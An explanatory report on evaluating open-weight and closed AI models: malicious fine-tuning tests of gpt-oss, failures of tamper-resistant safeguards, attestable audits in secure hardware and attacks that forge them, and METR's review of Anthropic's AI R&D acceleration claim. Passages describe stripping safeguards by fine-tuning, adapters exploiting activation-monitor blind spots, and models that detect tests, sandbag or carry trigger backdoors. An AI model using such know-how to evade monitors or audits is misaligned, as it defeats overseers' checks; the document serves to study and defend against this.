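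They ran their tests on a near-final checkpoint, which they say had similar abilities to the released model. They warn that their figures are not exactly comparable with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which come from the released model.

For biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI did not train the three open rivals further, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison is therefore cautious, since it should exaggerate how much gpt-oss adds to the danger.

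### Results in biology and cyber

The table combines comparisons reported by Wallace and colleagues with expert scores from the model card and the paper. The troubleshooting test uses 52 laboratory procedures that experts wrote from their own work and that are not available online.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against the three open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
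| Hands-on knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 | Above a strong individual (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Long questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference | Above the estimate of 20% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three | Below a strong individual (36.4%) |

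SecureBio ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. So gpt-oss outscored existing open models on some tests, and Wallace and colleagues accept that releasing it may have slightly increased biological risk.

Further training improved gpt-oss's hacking ability much less. After practising on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, the model scored slightly higher on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and it still trailed o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. OpenAI made 30 attempts at each, so a success rate of up to about 10% remains possible. The paper and the model card give conflicting accounts of whether any model succeeded when given hints.

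Wallace and colleagues offer a good explanation for the small gain. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too early. Newer open models have fewer of these weaknesses, and Kimi K3 has since completed a different simulated network attack, so the gpt-oss result is weak evidence of what an attacker could get from today's open models.

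### From the results to the release

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The altered gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall, so OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it was below High too. OpenAI also argued that existing open models came close to gpt-oss on most biology tests, so releasing it would add little to what attackers could already download. Wallace and colleagues say these findings were part of the reason OpenAI released the model.

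The argument from o3 depends on where the threshold for High lies, and OpenAI had recently treated its ChatGPT Agent product as High in biology. On hands-on knowledge, the altered gpt-oss beat a strong individual expert but not the experts' consensus. An outsider cannot tell which of these comparisons matters, because OpenAI did not publish its cut-offs.

### What METR could review

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. According to METR (2025), the reviewers initially received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from an altered version of o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. They also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. METR gave its initial comments before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss, and later read the published paper.

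OpenAI asked METR for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, but did not ask whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to the paper's early draft.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In response, OpenAI corrected an error that had inflated scores on ProtocolQA and reran every model. It also added training data on spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, described the imagined attacker more clearly, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. METR counts eight of its recommendations as implemented and says OpenAI counted nine. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers. It declined,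 for example, to rerun every test with software that makes several attempts and keeps the best, because it expected little gain.

ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 fell short of the expert baseline, so the finding that o3 was below High may have depended largely on it. OpenAI has since added the troubleshooting test, on which o3 also falls short of experts, so the finding has more support.

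METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. METR could therefore confirm that OpenAI had improved the experiment, but not that the results fell below thresholds set in advance.

### Meta's comparison with existing models

Meta made a simpler argument in September 2025 when it released Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Song, Ney and colleagues (2025) conclude that CWM poses no severe risks beyond those of existing AI models. A later version of the report (Meta, 2026) gives the evidence, mainly that CWM is no more capable than open models people can already download. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

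| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity knowledge | 63.6 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 61.4 |
| Hacking puzzles solved within ten attempts | 25.0 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 40.7 |
| Work with dangerous pathogens | 31.2 | 33.2 | 39.4 | 48.1 |
| Errors in laboratory procedures | 17.7 | 12.5 | 15.9 | 25.0 |

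CWM does not score highest on any of these tests. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice on a hacking puzzle instead of attempting it, which may have lowered its score. If so, the true baseline is higher than the table shows and CWM is further below it, which would help Meta's case.

Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, Meta did not train CWM to be dangerous when assessing it. Meta assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is the weakest part of its argument, because one skilled person can alter the model and post the result online for everyone, including users without that expertise. Casper and colleagues note that people have already trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Meta acknowledges that a fuller assessment would include malicious training and says it plans to add it.

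The omission matters because further training may not improve all the models equally. A model with untapped ability could gain more than the others, so CWM might not stay behind them, and Meta's tests would not reveal this.

### When each release raises the baseline

Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense because, if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding the new one prevents little harm and deprives honest users of something useful. But this reasoning becomes a problem when many developers apply it one after another.

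Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of some dangerous ability, and each developer is willing to release a model that scores up to 3 points higher than the current best. After n releases, the best score could be as high as

40 + 3n

Ten releases could raise the top score to 70%, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. The top score would never rise if developers released only models that were no better than the current best on any test. Meta's argument is close to this strict rule, while OpenAI's allows small increases. Even the strict rule is hard to apply, because CWM and gpt-oss differ by one puzzle out of the 40 hacking puzzles in Meta's test. The rule also ignores the cost of running a model. CWM is one-fifteenth the size of Qwen3-Coder, so more people can afford to run it.

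The baseline changed even while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. The company first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI cites their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Seven weeks after its release, gpt-oss was part of Meta's baseline, with the highest score on four of the five tests in the table above. By November 2026, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a new family of open models, was using Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 as its reference models for safety.

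Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release making a large jump. They recommend also judging each model against a fixed level of risk, which would prevent this gradual increase provided that the developer publishes the level before testing. Arguing that a model is no worse than existing ones is reasonable when the model is far from dangerous, but it gives no reassurance once the existing models are dangerous. CWM already scored about as well as human experts on the virology and pathogen tests.

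### Claims that safeguards survive tampering

Developers would have less to worry about if safeguards survived further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method meant to keep a model from regaining knowledge useful for weapons. The paper reported that TAR withstood most of 28 attacks, some lasting thousands of training steps (small updates to the weights). Another method, RepNoise, was meant to keep a model refusing harmful questions.

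In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested both methods on the models that the methods' inventors had published. The original RepNoise test always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack with five seeds. In several settings, the most harmful of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

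Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in TAR. After TAR was applied, a Llama model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, no better than guessing. The original paper reported that two of the attacks left the score there and a third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated these three attacks with five seeds each, the highest-scoring run of each attack passed 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The original results were within the range they measured, but were not the worst outcomes.

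The protection in an early version of the TAR model failed without any further training. Putting the questions in Llama's usual chat format and reading the full answers raised the model's score above 45%. The model already had the knowledge, but the original test had failed to bring it out. A later version fixed this but became too cautious about harmless biology. Training on harmless examples also undid much of the protection, and 100 examples were enough to do so for RepNoise.

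Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over the 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one method with the same data. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the worst result matters more than the average. They suggest copying the ratings for burglar-resistant safes, which certify that a safe withstands an expert with specified tools for a specified time. A developer could similarly claim that a safeguard survives a specified kind of training, up to a set number of steps and over a set number of random seeds.

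Later tests have been no kinder to these defences. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with published defences. They used nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each kind on each model. Each model's score was

worst-case harmfulness = highest harmfulness over all attacks and settings that keep at least 90% of the model's original ability

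Ability means the score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Without the condition on ability, an attack could produce a model that agrees to every request but is too damaged to help anyone. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1, and every model's worst case was above 0.74. Casper and colleagues report a similar gap between claims and later tests. Papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples, but the best defence that outsiders have tested lasted several hundred steps.

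Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data looks more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes this approach, and Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, say it can produce models that resist thousands of steps of further training. But such an attack may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and a model that never learned a topic can still answer questions about it when given a textbook. OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company filtered out hazardous biology data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in the same way.

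### When harmless training weakens a model

Most people who train an open-weight model further want it to know their products or write in their style, not to become dangerous. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how such ordinary training affects safety. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on each of two popular collections of ordinary questions and answers, with five random seeds for each combination. They then sent each resulting model 440 harmful requests and used an LLM to count how many the model fulfilled.

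Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the amount depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through one of the collections, Llama models trained with the same data and settings could fulfill 73% or 82% of the harmful requests, a difference of about 40 requests.

To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the training questions itself and then trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less, which suggests that the new content causes most of the increase. Part of the increase may have another explanation. The paper describes both models as trained to follow instructions, but its links lead to versions without that training. If those versions were tested, the models may have become more harmful partly because they learned to answer requests at all. That would not undermine the broader finding, since Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which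 GPT-3.5 Turbo and a chat version of Llama 2, both with safety training, also became more harmful after training on the same two collections.

The pharmacy company might train its model on old customer conversations so that it sounds more like the staff. The developer's 2% figure would no longer apply, and neither would test results from another copy trained on the same conversations with a different seed. The company has to test the exact checkpoint it plans to use. If it trains five copies and keeps the one with the lowest harmful-response rate, it should test that copy again on new prompts, in case the low score was partly luck.

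## Attestable Audits and proof by secure hardware

Anyone can rerun a safety test on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, but the developer of a closed model will not hand over its weights. The auditor also needs to keep the test prompts secret, because a developer that sees them can train on them. Users want proof that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested, which Meta's leaderboard score for Llama 4 did not provide.

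In June 2025, *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, proposed a way to meet all three needs. The developer and the auditor each load their secret into a sealed part of a computer, which runs the test and signs the result.

### How a sealed processor proves what it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the machine's owner and operating system never receive. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks, and cloud companies rent out larger ones under the name "confidential computing".

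A TEE can also prove to an outsider which software it is running, through a process called remote attestation. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded, known as the measurement. The outsider sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing the measurement and the number with a private key that the manufacturer vouches for. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for the outsider. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match software the outsider trusts, and the random number must be the one just sent, so that an old report can't be reused.

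The measurement is of little use unless somebody has read the software it identifies. Schnabl and colleagues therefore keep only the weights and the test secret. The software that handles them is public, so anyone can read it, rebuild it and confirm that its hash matches the measurement.

### Preparing, auditing and serving a model

The first step, which is optional, quantizes a model that is too big for the TEE used in the audit. A TEE creates a public key for encryption and a private key that never leaves it. It signs the public key along with its measurement, since otherwise the cloud operator could substitute its own key and read the weights. The developer checks the signature, encrypts the weights and uploads them. The TEE decrypts and quantizes them, returns the smaller model encrypted, and publishes a signed record of both models' hashes in a public log.

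In the second step, a fresh TEE runs the audit. The auditor has already agreed the test code and test data with a regulator. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test, and neither can read the other's upload. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area that stops code hidden in either upload from interfering with the signing software. It then publishes a single overall result with a signed record:

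audit record = signature over (measurement, hash of model, hash of test code and data, result)

The hashes stop the developer from attaching the result to another model and stop the auditor from later claiming that a different test produced it.

Attestable Audits says that the record covers the result, but the final signing step in its pseudocode lists only the hashes of the model and the test. If a system followed the pseudocode exactly, somebody could change the published score without invalidating the signature. Adding the result to the signed list would fix this.

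The third step serves the model to users. Another TEE downloads the earlier records and includes them in its own attestation. The developer loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash does not match the one in the records. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives a reply with its own record:

reply record = signature over (measurement, hash of model, prompt, reply, audit result)

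The user can look up the model's hash in the public log and find the test that was run on it. If the reply is dangerous, the user can also show a regulator that the reply came from an audited model.

If the version of Llama 4 on LMArena had run this way, nobody would have had to take Meta's word for its hash. The scheme would also catch a late change to a model, because the updated checkpoint would need a new audit. A deployer renting an open-weight model could use the last step alone, because it already knows the hash of the genuine weights. The host's attestation would then be much stronger evidence than a statistical comparison of answers.

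Publishing only one overall number limits how much of the weights or the test can leak, but it also means that nobody can read the model's answers, so outsiders could not have people label a sample of them to find the judge's error rates. If the developer agreed, an auditor could have the test code release a few dozen answers to a government institute.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a news summarisation task and ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. Nitro has no GPU, so the model ran on four CPU cores with its weights cut to 4 bits. The table compares this setup with the same 4-bit model outside a TEE and with a 16-bit version on a GPU.

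| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU score | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No TEE, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No TEE, graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the audits cost 21.7 times as much as running them on a graphics processor. That figure appears to compare an ordinary processor without a TEE ($2.61) with a graphics processor ($0.12). Running the audits in the TEE cost about 48 times as much as on the graphics processor. Most of the increase comes from using an ordinary processor, and the TEE roughly doubles the cost because it needs a larger rented machine.

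A single audit is affordable at these rates. Generating 400 answers of 512 tokens each, the length of a full HarmBench run, would take about 31 hours and cost $12, compared with 17 minutes and 25 cents on the graphics processor. Serving users this way is impractical because a 200-token reply would take almost two minutes.

### What a quantized model's score proves

The first step lets a developer audit the quantized model and serve the full one. The signed records then link the user's reply to the full model, the full model to its quantized copy, and the copy to the audit result. They prove that the quantized model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

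On MMLU, the quantized model scored 7.5 points lower than the 16-bit version, with a 95% range of about 1 to 14 points if the two sets of answers are independent. Formatting may explain much of the gap, because the software could not read about a tenth of the quantized model's answers, and the model scored 57.4% on the rest. The 16-bit set-up also allowed longer inputs. But a full model with more knowledge than its audited copy may also be more useful to someone planning harm, and an audit of the copy would understate that risk.

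The safety results are too imprecise to show whether quantization makes a model less safe. The quantized model gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts, which is compatible with a rate from 1.4% to 4.1%. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that quantization may have little effect on toxicity, since the 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers. But with so few toxic answers, the test could fail to detect that one version gives them nearly twice as often as another. ToxicChat also consists mostly of ordinary messages, with fewer than 2% attempting a jailbreak, so the test could easily miss that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

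A developer can avoid the problem by serving the quantized model it audited. Otherwise it should audit the full model, which requires a TEE with graphics processors.

### Secure graphics processors and the first pilots

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version with secure graphics processors could run at an overhead as low as five times the ordinary cost. The hardware has performed much better. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured the secure mode of NVIDIA's H100 for Anonym, a company owned by Mozilla. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Because they divide by the slower speed, these figures are the increase in cost per token, and speed fell by 15.0% and 17.5%. A similar penalty would raise the $0.12 cost in the Cambridge test to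 about $0.14 or $0.15.

NVIDIA's newer B200 can perform better in secure mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that secure mode reduced throughput by 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai and have an interest in the result, but they describe each configuration in detail. They also ran a 229-billion-parameter model across eight processors with the traffic between them encrypted. Older graphics processors could run in secure mode only one at a time, which ruled out large models. Running a model across several machines remains a problem, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure it. Neither benchmark tested whether the protection holds against an attacker.

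*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel processors with an H100 to attest to more of a model's history, including further training, quantization, evaluation and chats with users. Training data is often too big for the TEE's memory, so the software reads records in random order from an ordinary disk that an attacker could alter. PAL\*M hashes each record as it arrives and combines the hashes into a total that doesn't depend on their order. The whole system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

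Few customers can use such features yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for renting access to models, offered attested answers through its interface. But Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a TEE, with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

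Auditors have begun to try related methods. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The test used an H100's secure mode to run the institute's biology questions on an open model, which stood in for Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an August 2026 test as the first of its kind on a leading closed model. Google and the auditing organisation AVERI took part, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the benchmarking group MLCommons supplied the unpublished prompts. CAISI is also working with OpenMined and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

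These pilots address the secrecy of weights and prompts, but someone who uses a Google model through Vertex AI still has no signed record linking a reply to the version that was tested.

### Attacks on the hardware

An attestation can be trusted only if the chip keeps its signing key secret and measures its software correctly. Researchers have repeatedly broken both protections.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any report with it. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work with no protection. A dishonest developer with such a key could sign a record saying that its model gave no harmful answers, without running the test.

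A second attack needs only brief physical access to the machine. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 worth of parts to make a rogue system on an Intel server pass attestation as a trusted one. Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to keep out attackers with physical access, but these results show that it is not enough on Intel's current servers. Intel and AMD say their TEEs are not meant to resist physical attacks, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

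Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets a malicious cloud operator forge attestations on AMD processors, and *SKYFALL* describes another attack that leaks data from AMD's TEEs. Such a leak could expose the weights or the test even if every signature were genuine.

An attacker may also redirect the user instead of attacking the chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tried seven ways of tying an attestation to an internet connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine after the user had checked a genuine one. The flaw affects the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. Signing each reply, as Schnabl and colleagues do, should help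 against a simple diversion, but not if the compromised machine has a stolen signing key.

Who controls the building therefore matters a great deal. A developer that tests a model in its own data centre has a motive to forge a record and the access to do it. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from specific processors known to be in secure places. In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon made the TEE and ran the data centre, so users would have to trust Amazon instead of the developer, which is an improvement if Amazon has no stake in the score.

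Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on several makes of TEE, so that a forger would have to break all of them to deceive someone who checked every record. But each extra make gives a thief another chance to steal the weights or the test, since breaking any one of them would be enough.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing anything about the secret inputs. A developer could publish a hash of its weights and then prove that the model with that hash gave 20 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, according to a stated judge. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights, and a stolen signing key would not let the developer fake a result.

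Such a proof is difficult to produce because it has to cover every arithmetic operation the model performs, and an 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion per token. A test of 400 long answers takes more than 3,000 trillion operations, not counting the judge's. Bicakci considers the computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) treats TEEs as the alternative that requires less computation.

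*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a proof about a piece of software does not show that the same software is answering the user. Even if proving the audit took little compute, the developer would still have to supply another proof with each reply or serve the model from a TEE.

Spot checks are a compromise that takes less work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies them to further training and to everyday use of a model. In general, the company running the model first commits to a record of its work that it cannot later alter, and an auditor then checks parts chosen at random. If the company cheated on 5% of the parts, checking 60 random parts would catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The same check would almost certainly miss a company that cheated on a single reply in a million.

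### Hardware for international agreements

Governments that want to check each other's models face the same problem with more powerful opponents. Scher and Thiergart examined how the United States and China might do it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They judged secure testing in TEEs "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined state. Later attacks support that doubt, since some needed only a hobbyist's budget.

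Alternatives to secure hardware rely more on people. Inspectors could watch the tests, or two countries could use a data centre that both trust. One country could repeat part of the other's work, or retest a model through its public interface after release to see whether it still behaves like the version tested. Inspectors can see more than a fixed test program allows, but they may also learn secrets that a government wants to protect.

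*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case, together with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. The case would erase the signing key if anyone tried to open it. This would make it much harder to attach a device to the memory, as Chuang and colleagues did. Every country involved could inspect the design.

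The second processor could sign test results without revealing the model, or stop a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. It could also block a chip that missed a required software update, so countries would have to agree on who controls the updates. The cases do not exist yet, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

### What a valid signature leaves open

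Bicakci states the main limit: "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." It also does not certify that the auditor wrote a good test. A clean result on 30 requests is weak evidence even if a TEE signed it, and a judge that misses half the harmful answers will also miss them inside a TEE. Keeping the test secret makes these flaws harder for the public to notice, so the regulator that approves the test has to examine the prompts and the judge carefully.

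If the judge is a closed model on another company's servers, the TEE must send the answers there, and the attestation no longer covers the whole test. An auditor could avoid this by loading an open-weight judge into the TEE.

Users should get the same set-up that was audited. Fable 5.1's results showed how much a system prompt alone can change the rate of harmful answers, and outsiders could not detect such a difference from a hash of the weights. The records should also cover the system prompt, the filters and settings such as temperature, as Microsoft's policy partly does.

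A signature cannot show that a model lacks a behaviour nobody tested, such as one triggered by a secret phrase. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or its developer might have trained it to score badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues describe making tests robust to such training as "a very difficult open problem". Secure hardware could help by attesting to how the developer trained the model, but someone would still have to recognise suspicious training.

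### ServeGuard and proofs about the weights

A proof about a model's weights could cover prompts that nobody has tried. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) attempts such a proof for one narrow property of adapters, which are small add-ons that adjust some of a model's weights. In the paper's scenario, a company runs a public model and gets an adapter from a publisher that wants to keep part of the adapter secret. The company also monitors the model's internal activity for signs of trouble.

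Such a monitor measures only part of that activity. GPT-2, a small early language model, represents each token with 768 numbers at each layer. A monitor of the kind Dahlem and Vieira study measures one part of a layer and misses 640 of those numbers. A malicious adapter could respond to a signal in those 640 numbers without changing anything the monitor measures.

Inspecting the adapter does not reveal this, because honest adapters also use the blind dimensions. Honest and malicious adapters overlapped on every measure of this use that Dahlem and Vieira tried. They therefore have the publisher build the adapter so that it cannot read the blind dimensions, and prove that it was built this way.

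Let x be the model's internal activity and Mx the part the monitor sees. The adapter adds BAx, where the matrix A selects what to read and B turns it into a change in the model's behaviour. The publisher must build A so that

A = CM

for some matrix C. A signal d that the monitor cannot see has Md = 0, so the adapter's response to it is

BAd = BCMd = 0

Suppose the activity had only three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the monitor read only the first two. The adapter could read 2x₁ − x₂, but not 2x₁ − x₂ + 5x₃, because the 5x₃ term would let in a signal hidden from the monitor.

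The publisher then proves in zero knowledge that A = CM, without revealing A or C. This takes far less computation than proving the result of a safety test, because the proof covers one matrix equation instead of every step of running the model. The proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds to produce and less than 0.35 seconds to check, and its size was about 6 kilobytes. In experiments on a model with half a billion parameters, adapters built this way kept 98–99% of their usefulness.

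The proof holds for every possible prompt, which no test can match, but it shows little about safety in general. An adapter that gives instructions for poisons whenever a user asks could pass, since the proof covers only signals hidden from the monitor. The certificate is also of little use if the monitor tracks the wrong dimensions or fails to flag what it detects. Nor does it cover the underlying public model, which may also respond to hidden signals.

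The certificate also doesn't prove that a host is running the certified adapter. Dahlem and Vieira's software checks the files when a company loads them, but a customer who only rents access has to trust the host to run that check. Attestation from a TEE could give the customer evidence that the host is running the certified adapter, subject to the same doubts about the hardware.

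## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The comparison is with the speed of the work without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This matters for safety because when models help build their successors, developers have less time to find faults and repair safeguards before a more capable model arrives.

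This claim concerns how quickly a whole series of models improves, including models that Anthropic has never released, and how much of the improvement comes from AI, so nobody could check it by testing one checkpoint. METR, the evaluator that had reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, examined Anthropic's internal records and published two documents on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much the company's progress has sped up. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares the August claim with the evidence Anthropic had at the time.

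### What the public version left out

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version of the August report, which METR could read, was less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

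The public statement was accurate on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two. But it was misleading, because a reader would have assumed that Anthropic was safely below a line the company thought it might have crossed.

The line matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, has a threshold at a factor of two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

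METR had criticised an earlier report more severely. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

### What internal records add

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, headcount, training compute and how much Anthropic's staff used AI. The data also included metrics from separate stages of training and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from METR's assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential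 RSI in 2027* (2026). This was far more access than METR had for gpt-oss, when it could question the researchers for one hour.

Brinsa notes that METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to do so. METR had Anthropic's recorded scores for them, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. If employees got a model in March and the public got it in June, an outsider relying on release dates would date that advance three months too late. They would also miss any model that Anthropic used internally but never released.

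Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes a lasting change of pace more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace.

Records can also help explain why models improved. A company might get better models by increasing its training compute more quickly, and nobody could tell from the weights alone. METR saw the compute figures and confidently ruled out this explanation. In interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

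Some internal evidence is weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for computers to run them, and may learn nothing useful from them.

### How METR estimated the acceleration

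Anthropic combines its models' results on many benchmarks into one score, called AECI, which is its version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared how quickly this score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = yearly rise in the score since October 2025 / yearly rise in the score before October 2025

METR's main estimate of the acceleration is 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9, a score that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19.

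The range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but the index also depends on assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. A rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark may be a small or a large improvement, depending on how difficult the last tasks are. With other reasonable assumptions, METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

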